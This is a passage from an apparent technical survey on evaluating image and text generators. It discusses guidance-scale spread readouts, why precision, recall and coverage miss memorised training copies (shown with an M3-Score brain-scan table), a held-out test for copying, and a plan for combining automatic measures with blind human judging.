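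SiT-XL/2, the flow-matching model, showed nearly the same pattern. In all six classes, it had too much spread at scale 1 and too little at scales 4, 8 and 16. At scale 2, it had too little spread in five classes, and ZID assigned no direction to the sixth.

Precision and recall also distinguish the two ends of the sweep, so the readout's main advantages are its sign and its significance test. Precision alone can be confusing. In another class, it fell from 0.89 at scale 2 to 0.70 at scale 8, which could be mistaken for a return to the faults of weak guidance.

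However, the readout measures spread, not realism, so distorted pictures with the right amount of variety could pass. It also gives no direction when the similarity measures conflict, as they did for an older CIFAR-10 diffusion model at 15 and 25 sampling steps. So far, the only evidence for the readout comes from Chen's own experiments.

### Copies of the training images

None of these measures penalises a generator for copying its training images. If the reference set is the training set, every copied image is identical to a reference image, so precision is 1. A generator that returned all the training images would also have a recall of 1 and an FID of 0.

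Recall can be perfect even when the generated set is just two copied training images. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives the example of the two training images that are farthest apart. The ball around each one reaches the other, so it contains every training image, and precision and recall are both 1. This works only if the set has exactly two images. If it had thousands of copies of those two, each image's nearest neighbours would be identical to it, and the balls would have zero radius. Coverage would be low in either case, because few of the balls around real images contain one of the two.

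*M3-Score* therefore reports memorisation separately from realism and coverage. For each generated scan, it finds the distance to the nearest scan in the reference set. The memorisation rate is the share of generated scans for which this distance is below the median distance between a real scan and its nearest real neighbour. To test the rate, the researchers replaced some of a diffusion model's brain scans with almost exact copies of reference scans:

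| Scans | Memorisation rate | Squared MMD (lower is better) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no copies added | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.384 |
| 10% copies | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.674 |
| 30% copies | 0.308 | 0.035 | 0.906 |
| 50% copies | 0.506 | 0.017 | 0.982 |
| Real scans of other patients | 0.478 | 0 | 0.970 |

The set's MMD and coverage improved as it contained more copies. With 50% copies, its coverage was higher than that of real scans from other patients. The memorisation rate closely followed the number of copies.

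Real scans of other patients (last row) have a rate of about 0.5, because the threshold is a median. A perfect generator that copied nothing should have the same rate. *M3-Score* treats a lower rate as better, which can't be right for a very good generator. This diffusion model would also have a rate of about 0.5 if half its scans were replaced by copies. Its actual rate of 0.010 is low partly because its scans are farther from real scans than real scans are from each other.

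The test is also limited by its reference set, which held 500 scans, while the model had trained on 38,781. If a generator copied training scans outside this set, the test would not distinguish the copies from other real scans, and the generator's rate would again be about 0.5.

A stricter test compares generated images with real images that the researcher set aside before training:

1. For each held-out image, find the distance to the nearest image in the whole training set.
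2. Choose a very small distance, such as one that only 1% of held-out images fall below.
3. Find the share of generated images that fall below the same distance.

A share near 1% gives no sign of copying, while a share of 10% would be strong evidence of it. For medical images, the held-out scans should come from different patients, since neighbouring slices from the same patient are nearly identical.

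Looking at the closest pairs also helps. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) shows generated faces next to their nearest training images, found with CLIP features. This can reveal an obvious copy, but a few rows of faces can't establish how often copying occurs. A network may also place a mirrored or cropped copy far from the original, so a second set of features is useful.

### Evaluating one image generator and one text generator

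Before generating anything, we should fix the sampling settings and the number of samples, and set aside real data that the generator has never seen. The measurements then answer these questions in turn:

| Question | Image generator | Text generator |
|---|---|---|
| What would real data score? | Every measure below, real against real | The same |
| How far is the whole set from the reference set? | FD on DINOv2 features, and FID for comparison with older papers | MAUVE with two embedding models |
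| Are the samples realistic? | Precision and density | Realism coordinate at λ = 0.9, and clusters with few human texts |
| Is variety missing? | Recall and coverage, with the signed readout when tuning guidance | Diversity coordinate at λ = 0.1, and clusters with few generated texts |
| Does the generator copy? | Distance to the nearest training image, against held-out images | Longest word sequence shared with a training text, against held-out texts |

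Nearest-neighbour measures also work on text embeddings. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) proposes one score for how far generated texts lie from the reference texts and another for how much the proportions of different texts differ between the two sets. On five collections of Wikipedia text, these scores gave similar results to precision and recall.

We need human judges to establish whether the samples look or read as real, because all these measures depend on what a network's features record. The judges should see generated and real samples mixed together, without knowing which is which, and should read texts in full. Judges of medical images should be specialists.

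To judge variety, people should compare whole grids of pictures or groups of texts for the same prompt. People also need to compare outputs when the measures disagree, or when the generator has to follow prompts. If one generator's output is more realistic and another's is more varied, the choice depends on the use. Someone illustrating a book may accept less variety, while someone making training data for a classifier probably can't.
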